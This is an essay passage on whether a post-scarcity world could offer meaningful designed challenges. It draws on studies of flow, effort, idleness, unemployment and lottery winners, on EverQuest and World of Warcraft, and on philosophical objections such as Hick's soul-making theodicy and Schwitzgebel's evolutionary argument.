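The usual argument for adjusting difficulty comes from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi. He used "flow" to mean complete absorption in an activity, and thought it happens when a task is about as hard as a person can manage. In 2015 Carlton Fong and colleagues pooled 28 studies and found a moderate correlation between flow and the balance of challenge and skill.

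Correlations like that could arise because people choose challenges in the things they already love. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the difficulty, but their results conflict. In 2008 Johannes Keller and Herbert Bless had people play Tetris at a speed that was too slow, too fast or matched to their performance, and the matched version was the most absorbing. But Christoph Klimmt and colleagues found in 2009 that 74 players of a shooting game enjoyed the easiest setting most. Derek Lomas and colleagues tested an online arithmetic game in 2013 on about 10,000 people and then on about 70,000. They expected moderate difficulty to keep people playing longest, but in nearly every comparison the easier version did.

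People may prefer easy versions partly because the sessions are short. A beginner at Tetris or arithmetic has plenty to learn even on the easiest level, and people take time to get bored. Half an hour of easy fun doesn't show whether people would like forty years of it.

People also don't always prefer the activities that absorb them. In 1989 Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre gave pagers to 78 workers and asked them at random moments for a week what they were doing. Csikszentmihalyi counted a report as flow when both challenge and skill were above the person's own average. By that measure, people were in flow in 54 percent of reports from work and 18 percent of reports from leisure. Yet they wished they were doing something else more often at work than in leisure.

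If that pattern holds, people freed from work wouldn't automatically take up something difficult like the violin. Many would watch television, as they do now, and say it was what they wanted. But they may watch it now only because work tires them, in which case the problem would shrink once the work was gone. A designer would need to find out whether tiredness is the cause before freeing everyone from work.

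### Making things and having nothing to do

People seem to value the results of their own effort. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely named this the IKEA effect in 2012. They had 52 people either assemble a plain IKEA storage box or inspect one that was already assembled, and then bid for it. Builders bid 78 cents on average and inspectors bid 48 cents. In another experiment, people who finished building bid $1.46, while those who had to stop before finishing bid 59 cents. Marko Sarstedt and colleagues found the main effect again in 2017.

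This is encouraging for a world where machines could make everything better than people can, because the boxes were identical and required no creativity. But if failure removes most of the value, as the result for the unfinished boxes suggests, the furniture maker who abandons a chair after a year may not feel that the year was worth it, despite Hurka's points.

Christopher Hsee and colleagues tested whether people need a reason to be busy. In 2010 they told 98 students to wait 15 minutes between two questionnaires. A student could hand in the first one nearby and sit, or walk to a more distant place and back, and would receive a chocolate either way. When both places had the same chocolate, 32 percent walked. When the chocolates were different but about equally attractive, 59 percent walked. The walkers felt happier afterwards. A flimsy reason was apparently enough to get more people moving,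 which is encouraging for designs that rely on artificial purposes, though the experiment covered only 15 minutes.

The best-known experiment on idleness had a harsher result. In 2014 Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone for 15 minutes with only their thoughts and a button that gave an electric shock. Among those who had said beforehand that they would pay to avoid the shock, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women pressed the button anyway. Some may have been curious rather than desperate. But the milder finding, that most people would rather do something than just think, held up when Nicholas Buttrick and colleagues tested about 2,500 people in 11 countries. This finding applies to people left with nothing to do, whereas a solved world would offer plenty of activities.

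### People who need not work

Unemployment is imperfect evidence about life without work because it also takes away money and standing. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the Austrian village of Marienthal after its only factory closed around 1930. People had far more time, yet borrowing from the village library fell by about half. Men walked more slowly and could hardly say how they had spent the day. Most families were also very poor, so nobody can tell how much of this came from losing work itself.

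Later studies have separated the causes better.

| People | Money | Standing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers in Marienthal | Fell sharply | Fell | They did less with more time |
| Refugees given cash or a job | About the same in both groups | Perhaps higher with a job | The job helped far more than the cash |
| Jobless Germans reaching retirement | Changed little | Rose | They became more satisfied with life |
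| Swedish lottery winners | Rose | Did not fall | They became more satisfied with life |

The best evidence that work itself matters comes from an experiment with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, published in 2022. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly divided 745 refugees into a group with paid work, a group that received about the same money without working, and a control group. The work improved people's mental well-being much more than the money did, and 66 percent of the workers were willing to continue without pay. But these people had fled their homes and had almost nothing else to do. A job gave them company, a timetable and a reason to go out, and a designer might provide any of these in another way.

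In 2014 Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed unemployed people in Germany as they officially retired. Their days hardly changed, but their satisfaction rose, apparently because nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. Much of the misery of unemployment may therefore come from the loss of standing in not doing what everyone else is expected to do, and that part would disappear if nobody were expected to work.

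Lottery winners are the closest match to the rich people Keynes worried about, and they make a better test because chance selected them. The early study behind Yudkowsky's remark about the hedonic treadmill included only 22 winners. In a 2020 study, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players five to 22 years after the draw. In contrast to the early study, they found that people who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little, and the difference showed no sign of fading.

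Most of the winners also kept working. In an earlier study, the same three economists and Matthew Notowidigdo found that winners' yearly earnings fell by only about 1 percent of the prize, so somebody who won a million kronor would earn about 11,000 less each year. The later study therefore shows that money needn't ruin people, but it contains few examples of life without work. Many winners could have cut back further and didn't, which may be weak evidence that people want to keep some work.

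### EverQuest and the easier game

Some people have spent time in both a harder and an easier version of the same imaginary world. EverQuest, the online role-playing game that Yudkowsky mentioned in 2002, was slow and unforgiving. World of Warcraft, released in 2004, removed much of the travelling, waiting and punishment. In *Fun Theory in EverQuest*, a long-time player uses Yudkowsky's laws to compare the two games.

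One EverQuest player thinks the game's tedious chores had a hidden social function. People waited for hours to win a pair of magic boots, and anyone who saw the boots knew how long the wearer had waited. The boots would have meant nothing if everybody had been given a pair. One death could wipe out hours of progress, which hurt enough to make people careful but was probably no worse than stubbing a toe. Groups were limited to six, so everyone had a role, and anyone who disliked their group could leave.

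The most useful detail is that the player regrets choosing a necromancer, a character who could fight alone and so advance quickly, and now wishes for one who would have been nearly useless without a group. Being able to fight alone looked like an advantage, but it removed what turned out to be the best part of the game.

This evidence is one person's memory of an intense period of youth. The player admits that they might have felt the same about World of Warcraft if they had been born five years later, and doesn't know how severely that game punishes death. Subscriber numbers also count against the player's preference. EverQuest had around half a million subscribers at its height, and World of Warcraft had 12 million in 2010, though it was also newer and better looking.

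But some of those millions later asked for the difficulty back. In 2019 Blizzard reopened an early version of World of Warcraft with much of the old inconvenience, and in 2023 it added servers where characters die permanently. Most players prefer the easier world, but a minority want the harder one, which is an argument for offering both.

### What no one can test yet

Everyone in these studies had an ordinary human mind, so the studies can't show whether Peer is missing anything, or whether people who removed their boredom would be glad of the change a century later.

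The studies also cover short periods compared with the lives people might lead in a utopia. The Swedish survey goes back 22 years, and only 29 years have passed since Deep Blue. Someone who happily plays chess for 29 years might still be sick of it after 300, as Williams predicted, but current lifespans are too short to test this.

The biggest gap in this test is that machines have so far overtaken people in one field at a time. Most chess players are still useful at work or at home, and they play to rest from that. Lee lost his place in Go but found a new role explaining AI to students and parents. The popularity of chess therefore can't refute Burke (2026), who doubts in *What if Everything Goes Right?* that hobbies could give people a purpose once they were redundant everywhere.

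Researchers could fill part of the gap with a bolder experiment, in which they paid everyone in a willing town a good income for ten years and had machines or outsiders do all the work. Nobody there would be poor or have employed neighbours to envy. But residents would know that the money would stop after ten years and that the rest of the world still needed human workers, such as nurses.

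## Answering the charge that designed challenge defeats itself

Some critics think that a life of optional difficulty makes no sense, however much people enjoy it. A ten-year trial in a willing town might show that people enjoy such a life, but that couldn't answer this objection. The critics' charge that designed challenge defeats itself covers at least five different arguments.

| Objection | Premises | Conclusion |
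|---|---|---|
| Futility | People abolished hardship because they were better off without it. Designed challenge puts hardship back. | The designer is undoing the work that made utopia possible. |
| Proof of too much | If struggle is good enough to build in, it was good enough to keep. Disease and poverty made people struggle. | People should have kept disease and poverty. |
| Fakery | A real obstacle exists for some reason other than to be overcome. A designed obstacle doesn't. | People who overcome designed obstacles achieve nothing real. |
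| Planning | Nobody can schedule a surprise or a free decision. A superintelligence that foresees everything has scheduled whatever it allows. | Nothing in a designed life is surprising or free. |
| Instability | People choose difficulty only when they have no easier way to be satisfied. In a solved world they can edit their desires or leave. | Designed challenge won't last. |

### Going back to eighteenth-century France

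Scott Alexander raises the futility objection to his own suggestion near the end of his *Book Review*. After suggesting that people in a solved world might live as Napoleon for a century, he asks whether it would be stupid to go through an industrial revolution and a singularity "only to end up back in 18th-century France", and answers "Not necessarily."

His main reason is that hardly anybody in eighteenth-century France had a life like Napoleon's. The country was full of starving peasants, prisoners and people with smallpox. Even Napoleon's life had dull stretches, which a designer could cut, and a player who hated the cold could invade somewhere warmer than Russia. Alexander thinks that some possible lives must hit a "sweet spot" between pleasure and difficult striving, and that the average life in history probably missed it. He also wonders whether people might alternate between bliss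 and gruelling stints in the past, since the bliss could be more fun afterwards.

Alexander doesn't discuss who would play the peasants and soldiers. The real Napoleonic wars killed several million people, and if the simulated soldiers can suffer, the designer has brought back that misery for one person's adventure. If they have no minds, nobody suffers, but the person playing Napoleon hasn't beaten anyone. The best solution would be to fill the armies with volunteers who want to be soldiers for a week. Austerlitz alone would need about 150,000 of them, so most people playing Napoleon would have to fight smaller battles.

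A marathon is a simpler test of the objection. A city spends a lot of money on trams so that nobody has to walk long distances, then closes its roads one Sunday so that 50,000 people can run 42 kilometres. The runners take the tram to work on Monday with sore legs, and nobody concludes that the trams were a waste.

Suppose 1,000 villagers each spend three hours a day carrying water, until somebody installs pipes. Fifty of them then take up running for an hour a day, so the village has replaced 3,000 daily hours of effort with 50. Even if all 1,000 ran for three hours a day, they could stay at home when they were ill, which they couldn't do when their families needed water. Designed challenge can therefore bring back the effort without the compulsion, which was most of what people hated about carrying water.

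The futility objection would be a fair criticism of the citizens in the Grasshopper's last vision, who undo their ancestors' work by making their survival depend on carpentry again. Their mistake was to remove everyone's way out, including their children's. A designer doesn't have to repeat that mistake, and the objection doesn't defeat a design that lets people stop.

### If struggle is good, why cure anything?

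Another critic might complain that the designer removed too much. Few people say this about utopia, but religious thinkers have long said something similar about the present world. The best-known modern version comes from John Hick, a British philosopher of religion. According to the course notes *John Hick's Theodicy*, he believed that God made the world as a place of "soul making" rather than a "hedonistic paradise". In his view, people start out morally unfinished and can grow only by dealing with real difficulties.

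Hick supported this by imagining a world where nothing causes harm. A murderer's knife turns to paper, a robbed bank fills up with money again, and a falling climber floats to the ground. Nobody needs to work, because not working does no harm, and nobody needs to worry about anyone else. Hick meant this as a warning, but it is close to what Bostrom calls a solved world. Anyone who agrees with Hick that such a world would lack something seems to need to explain why they would still cure smallpox.

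Yudkowsky's introduction to his series calls fun theory "the fully general reply to religious theodicy", while *Fun Theory*, the page that gathers the essays, calls it only part of such a reply. The reply is that the present world is badly designed even for building character. Nearly five million children a year die before they turn five. Struggle may do a great deal for a person's character, but a baby who dies of malaria has no chance to benefit from it. Dementia doesn't teach its victims patience either, because it destroys their ability to learn.

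Hick answered that soul-making continues after death, and that people feel deep compassion only for suffering that seems undeserved. The designer of a utopia can't rely on an afterlife to make up for a short childhood. His second answer is worse, because it makes the baby's death a lesson for somebody else. The philosopher Brian Earp, in *God and the problem of evil*, argues that soul-making isn't enough to reconcile a good God with the suffering and death of innocents.

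Hick also feared that if God began removing evils, there would be no natural place to stop until people had become robots. In their critique of his theodicy, the American philosophers Edward Madden and Peter Hare called this a slippery-slope fallacy. Parents routinely pull a child out of the road and tie her shoelaces without going on to take her exams for her.

The argument against the designer makes the same mistake of inferring that all struggle is good because some of it is. If a man walks the length of a marathon because soldiers have burned his village, his legs may hurt as much as a marathon runner's, and he may well become braver than the runner. But making people braver doesn't justify burning their village.

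Alexander gives another reason to think that soul-making doesn't require real victims. He imagines someone entering a simulation of nineteenth-century America, keeping their personality but not their modern knowledge. On waking, they would be embarrassed to learn that they had owned slaves and never questioned it. If the simulated slaves weren't conscious, this person would have learned something important about their own character without anyone being enslaved. A god who wanted to improve people's souls could presumably have used simulated victims too.

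The parallel with religion does make one of Yudkowsky's arguments look less secure. He wants stable rules instead of a superintelligence that makes exceptions for individuals. *Participatory Theodicy*, an essay on a Christian transhumanist website, attributes a similar argument to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. On this view, people can act rationally only in a universe with stable laws, and such laws inevitably hurt some of them. Hick likewise complains that the painless world he imagines would have to rely on "special providences".

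Yudkowsky can reply that a world could have stable laws and still have no malaria. But he could say the same about most of the harms he would keep. If every falling climber floated to the ground, that would also be a stable rule that a child could learn. A designer who lets climbers break their legs therefore can't justify it by saying that gravity is predictable, and has to argue that these climbers wanted a mountain where they could get hurt.

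This objection defeats a design that makes unwilling people suffer so that others can grow or feel useful, as Ruth's valley would without the doctor. It doesn't defeat a design in which people choose their own hardships and can refuse them.

### A box from a friend

Even a hardship that people choose may seem fake if somebody created it only to give them something to overcome. As Hammerton says in his review of Bostrom, some people would be satisfied with tasks an AI designed for them, but others would "still feel the sting". One of Yudkowsky's readers expected to resent any AI that could get her out of a difficulty but left her to deal with it. The experience would remind her of busywork at school.

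The premise that a real obstacle must exist for some reason other than to be overcome is false, at least if "real" means that the difficulty is real. Suppose a friend gives you a locked box with a letter inside and hides the combination in a cipher. She made the cipher only so that you could solve it, but it is still hard, you may fail, and solving it takes the same skill as breaking a code that nobody wanted you to read.

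A school worksheet has the same sort of origin as the box, since a teacher wrote it only for pupils to complete, yet it often feels pointless. Something other than origin must explain the difference. You can put the box on a shelf and forget about it, but a pupil can't refuse the worksheet. Your friend also made the box for you in particular, while the worksheet went to the whole class.

This suggests that designers should offer challenges rather than assign them. It also suggests that people should create most of one another's challenges, because a cipher that took a superintelligence a millionth of a second to make would be less of a present. *31 Laws of Fun* ends with advice for novelists that also applies here, which is that life won't become boringly easy for the characters as long as they can make things difficult for each other.

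The marathon shows that a goal's worth depends little on its origin. Michel Bréal, a French linguist, proposed the race for the first modern Olympics, in 1896. The official distance of 42.195 kilometres comes from the 1908 London Games, where the runners started at Windsor Castle and finished in front of the royal box. Although the distance is arbitrary, people have since made friends in training, raised large sums for hospitals and run in memory of their parents. The origin of the distance doesn't make a woman's run for her dead father fake.

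A goal's origin can lower its worth if people pursue it only because they are mistaken about where it came from. A simple test is to tell them the truth and see whether they still want to pursue it. The cipher passes because you already knew why your friend had made it. A hidden rescue service would fail. Signs at the foot of a mountain might warn climbers that nobody will come to help, while machines secretly catch everyone who falls. A climber who had trained for years to face a deadly mountain would be furious to find out about the machines.

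She would probably find out. If the mountain is supposed to kill one climber in a hundred, the chance that 500 climbers would all survive by luck is less than 1 percent. To keep the secret, the machines would have to fake deaths, and then the grief of families who didn't exist. An openly announced rescue service would save just as many lives, and the climbers would know about it. So the fakery objection defeats designs that rely on deception, including the secret guardian who helped Grant reach Eris in Armstrong's story. It also counts against designs that force people to take part.

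Opening the box matters less than curing a disease, but it is still a real achievement. A nurse who misses having patients has lost something in particular that a box can't replace. Her loss is different from what Chapman calls "lite nihilism", the feeling that nothing is meaningful enough.

### Surprises that somebody planned

A friend who makes you a box with a letter inside knows what the letter says, but it can still surprise you. The objection that planning a challenge defeats it is therefore too strong. It draws on *Sour Grapes* (1983), in which the philosopher Jon Elster discussed states that people can reach only as by-products of doing something else. For example, people can't become spontaneous or fall asleep by trying hard to. But it is much easier to produce such states in other people. A comedian can write a joke, rehearse it for weeks, and still make an audience laugh.

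Information theory can describe the difference exactly. It measures an event's surprise in bits, the number of times you must halve a probability of 1 to reach the probability you gave the event. If a friend has wrapped one of eight books, and you think each is equally likely, unwrapping it gives you three bits of surprise and your friend none. A superintelligence could therefore foresee every birthday present in the world without spoiling the surprise for the people who open them.

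Experiments also suggest that surprises can please people even when someone else has planned them. *The Pleasure Paradox of Big Buffs* (Psychology of Games, 2018) describes studies in which researchers planned small gifts and compliments for people. Those who didn't know where these had come from, or were puzzled by them, stayed happy for longer. They said they would have preferred to know, but knowing would have shortened their pleasure.

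Gandhi, Giuliano and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs That Entertain*, analysed 2.8 million matches of League of Legends, an online game in which two teams fight to destroy each other's base. They found that players like surprise and suspense, and dislike losing more than they like winning. The company behind the game decides what each character can do but not who wins, so designers can create the conditions for surprise without choosing the outcome.

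A superintelligence might find it harder to keep the two apart, because if it knows how Ruth's life will go under every possible set of rules, it may seem to choose her life whenever it chooses the rules. But foreseeing an outcome isn't the same as choosing it. In the $250 example, the AI decides what to do based on its prediction about one woman. A superintelligence could instead rule out any set of rules that would be bad for people in general and pick one of the rest at random.

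Suppose there are 1,000 acceptable patterns of weather for Ruth's valley, and the superintelligence picks one at random. It may then know exactly which frost will kill her potatoes, but it didn't pick that frost for her. She is in the same position as a farmer today, whose weather nobody chose. The drawback is that one of the other 999 patterns might have spared her a broken leg, and the superintelligence has to refuse to check.

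Yudkowsky wants people to have some planned surprises. He advises them to look forward to a better future without knowing exactly what the improvements will be. He had been playing a computer game that showed him at the start every ability he could ever acquire, and he thought this spoiled the pleasure of acquiring them. He published the essay on this on 15 January 2009, according to *Seq Rerun Justified Expectation of Pleasant Surprises*.

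Several game developers told him he was wrong. Players have to choose between abilities, often permanently, and if they can't see where each choice leads, they regret it later. One reader compared this to starting college without being allowed to see the graduation requirements. Another suggested that people get much of their enjoyment of a holiday from planning it. Jeroen Nawijn and colleagues found some evidence for this in a 2010 survey of 1,530 Dutch adults. People about to go on holiday were happier than people who weren't, but most were no happier than anyone else once they got back.

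Both sides can be right if the designer hides only things that don't affect people's choices. A friend can keep secret which book she has wrapped as a gift. But someone deciding whether to spend ten years learning to make violins, or whether to have a new emotion installed, should be able to find out what usually happens to people who make that choice.

The planning objection therefore defeats a design in which the superintelligence picks results for particular people, even if it picks kindly, but not one that sets general rules and leaves the results to the people who live under them.

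### Whether people would keep choosing it

The instability objection is the hardest to answer because it depends on what people would do. If human nature becomes as malleable as Bostrom expects, someone who got tired of difficulty could remove the wish for it, and a designer who cared about freedom could hardly forbid this. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Natural wireheadings formal request* argues that any utopia worth the name must let people modify themselves safely and choose their own fun. The commenter also doubts that anybody would keep wanting the same fun for very long.

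Marathon runners keep choosing difficulty. Nearly everyone who starts the New York City Marathon finishes it, although they could stop at any point and take the subway home. But they can't switch off the wish to finish. A runner in a solved world might be able to switch off that wish in the worst minute of the race and go home without regret.

Suppose that each year one person in 10,000 permanently removes their desire for challenge. After 10,000 years, 63 percent of the original population would have done it, and eventually everyone would. Now suppose that three in 10,000 of those people change their minds each year and restore the desire. The share without it would level off at 25 percent. The rate at which people restore the desire matters as much as the rate at which they remove it, but it could easily be zero, because someone who has lost all interest in challenge has little reason to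 want the interest back.

The self-reversing trial that guards against other risky edits would help here too. After ten years, the old desire would return for a month, and the person could then decide whether to remove it again. They would have recently lived both with and without it, which is a better basis for the decision than a bad minute in a race. Some people would renew the edit forever, but that would show the design had failed only if the designer had promised that everybody would love difficulty.

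The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel expects the opposite kind of instability. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he argues that struggle would return by itself. Evolution needs only traits that parents pass on and that affect how many descendants they have. Once any group of beings, human or artificial, reproduces faster than it dies off, its numbers will grow exponentially, and everyone else will have to compete with it for resources. He therefore suspects that a world without such competition wouldn't last.

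Suppose half of a population chose effortless bliss and had no children, while the other half kept its taste for difficulty, passed it on, and doubled every century. After 1,000 years, the second group would outnumber the first by 1,024 to one, even if nobody had died. More people than ever would be living a life of challenge, although half of the original population had left it.

But resources would soon run out. If ten billion people doubled their numbers every century, then after about 140 doublings, or 14,000 years, their bodies would contain every atom in the observable universe. They would run out of atoms much sooner, because nobody could travel more than 14,000 light years in that time. Schwitzgebel pictures a superintelligence that wants to turn a mountain into candy and finds that ten thousand others have different plans for the mountain.

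He doesn't think the competition would have to be violent. Evolution often rewards cooperation, and these beings might choose partners for their artistic taste or kindness. Either way, people would have something difficult and important to do, so Bostrom's problem of purpose would disappear.

Competition for resources would only partly help a designer, because its penalties wouldn't stay in proportion to people's mistakes, and people who had chosen a quiet life would still face it. If Schwitzgebel is right, the designer would have to limit challenge rather than supply it. A single superintelligence could perhaps prevent the competition by controlling how fast everyone multiplied, but it would have to stay in charge forever. Robin Hanson doubts that people like us would remain rich, peaceful and in control for long, and Schwitzgebel's argument gives one reason they might not.

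Being able to edit their desires would pull people towards ease, while competition would pull them towards struggle. Nobody knows which would be stronger, or whether a superintelligence could keep the two in balance, so the instability objection remains undecided. It would defeat a design that worked only if everyone kept choosing difficulty forever, but most designs don't need that. A runner who gives up marathons after forty years need not conclude that those years were a mistake. A designer would have more reason to worry if most people gave up in the first year.
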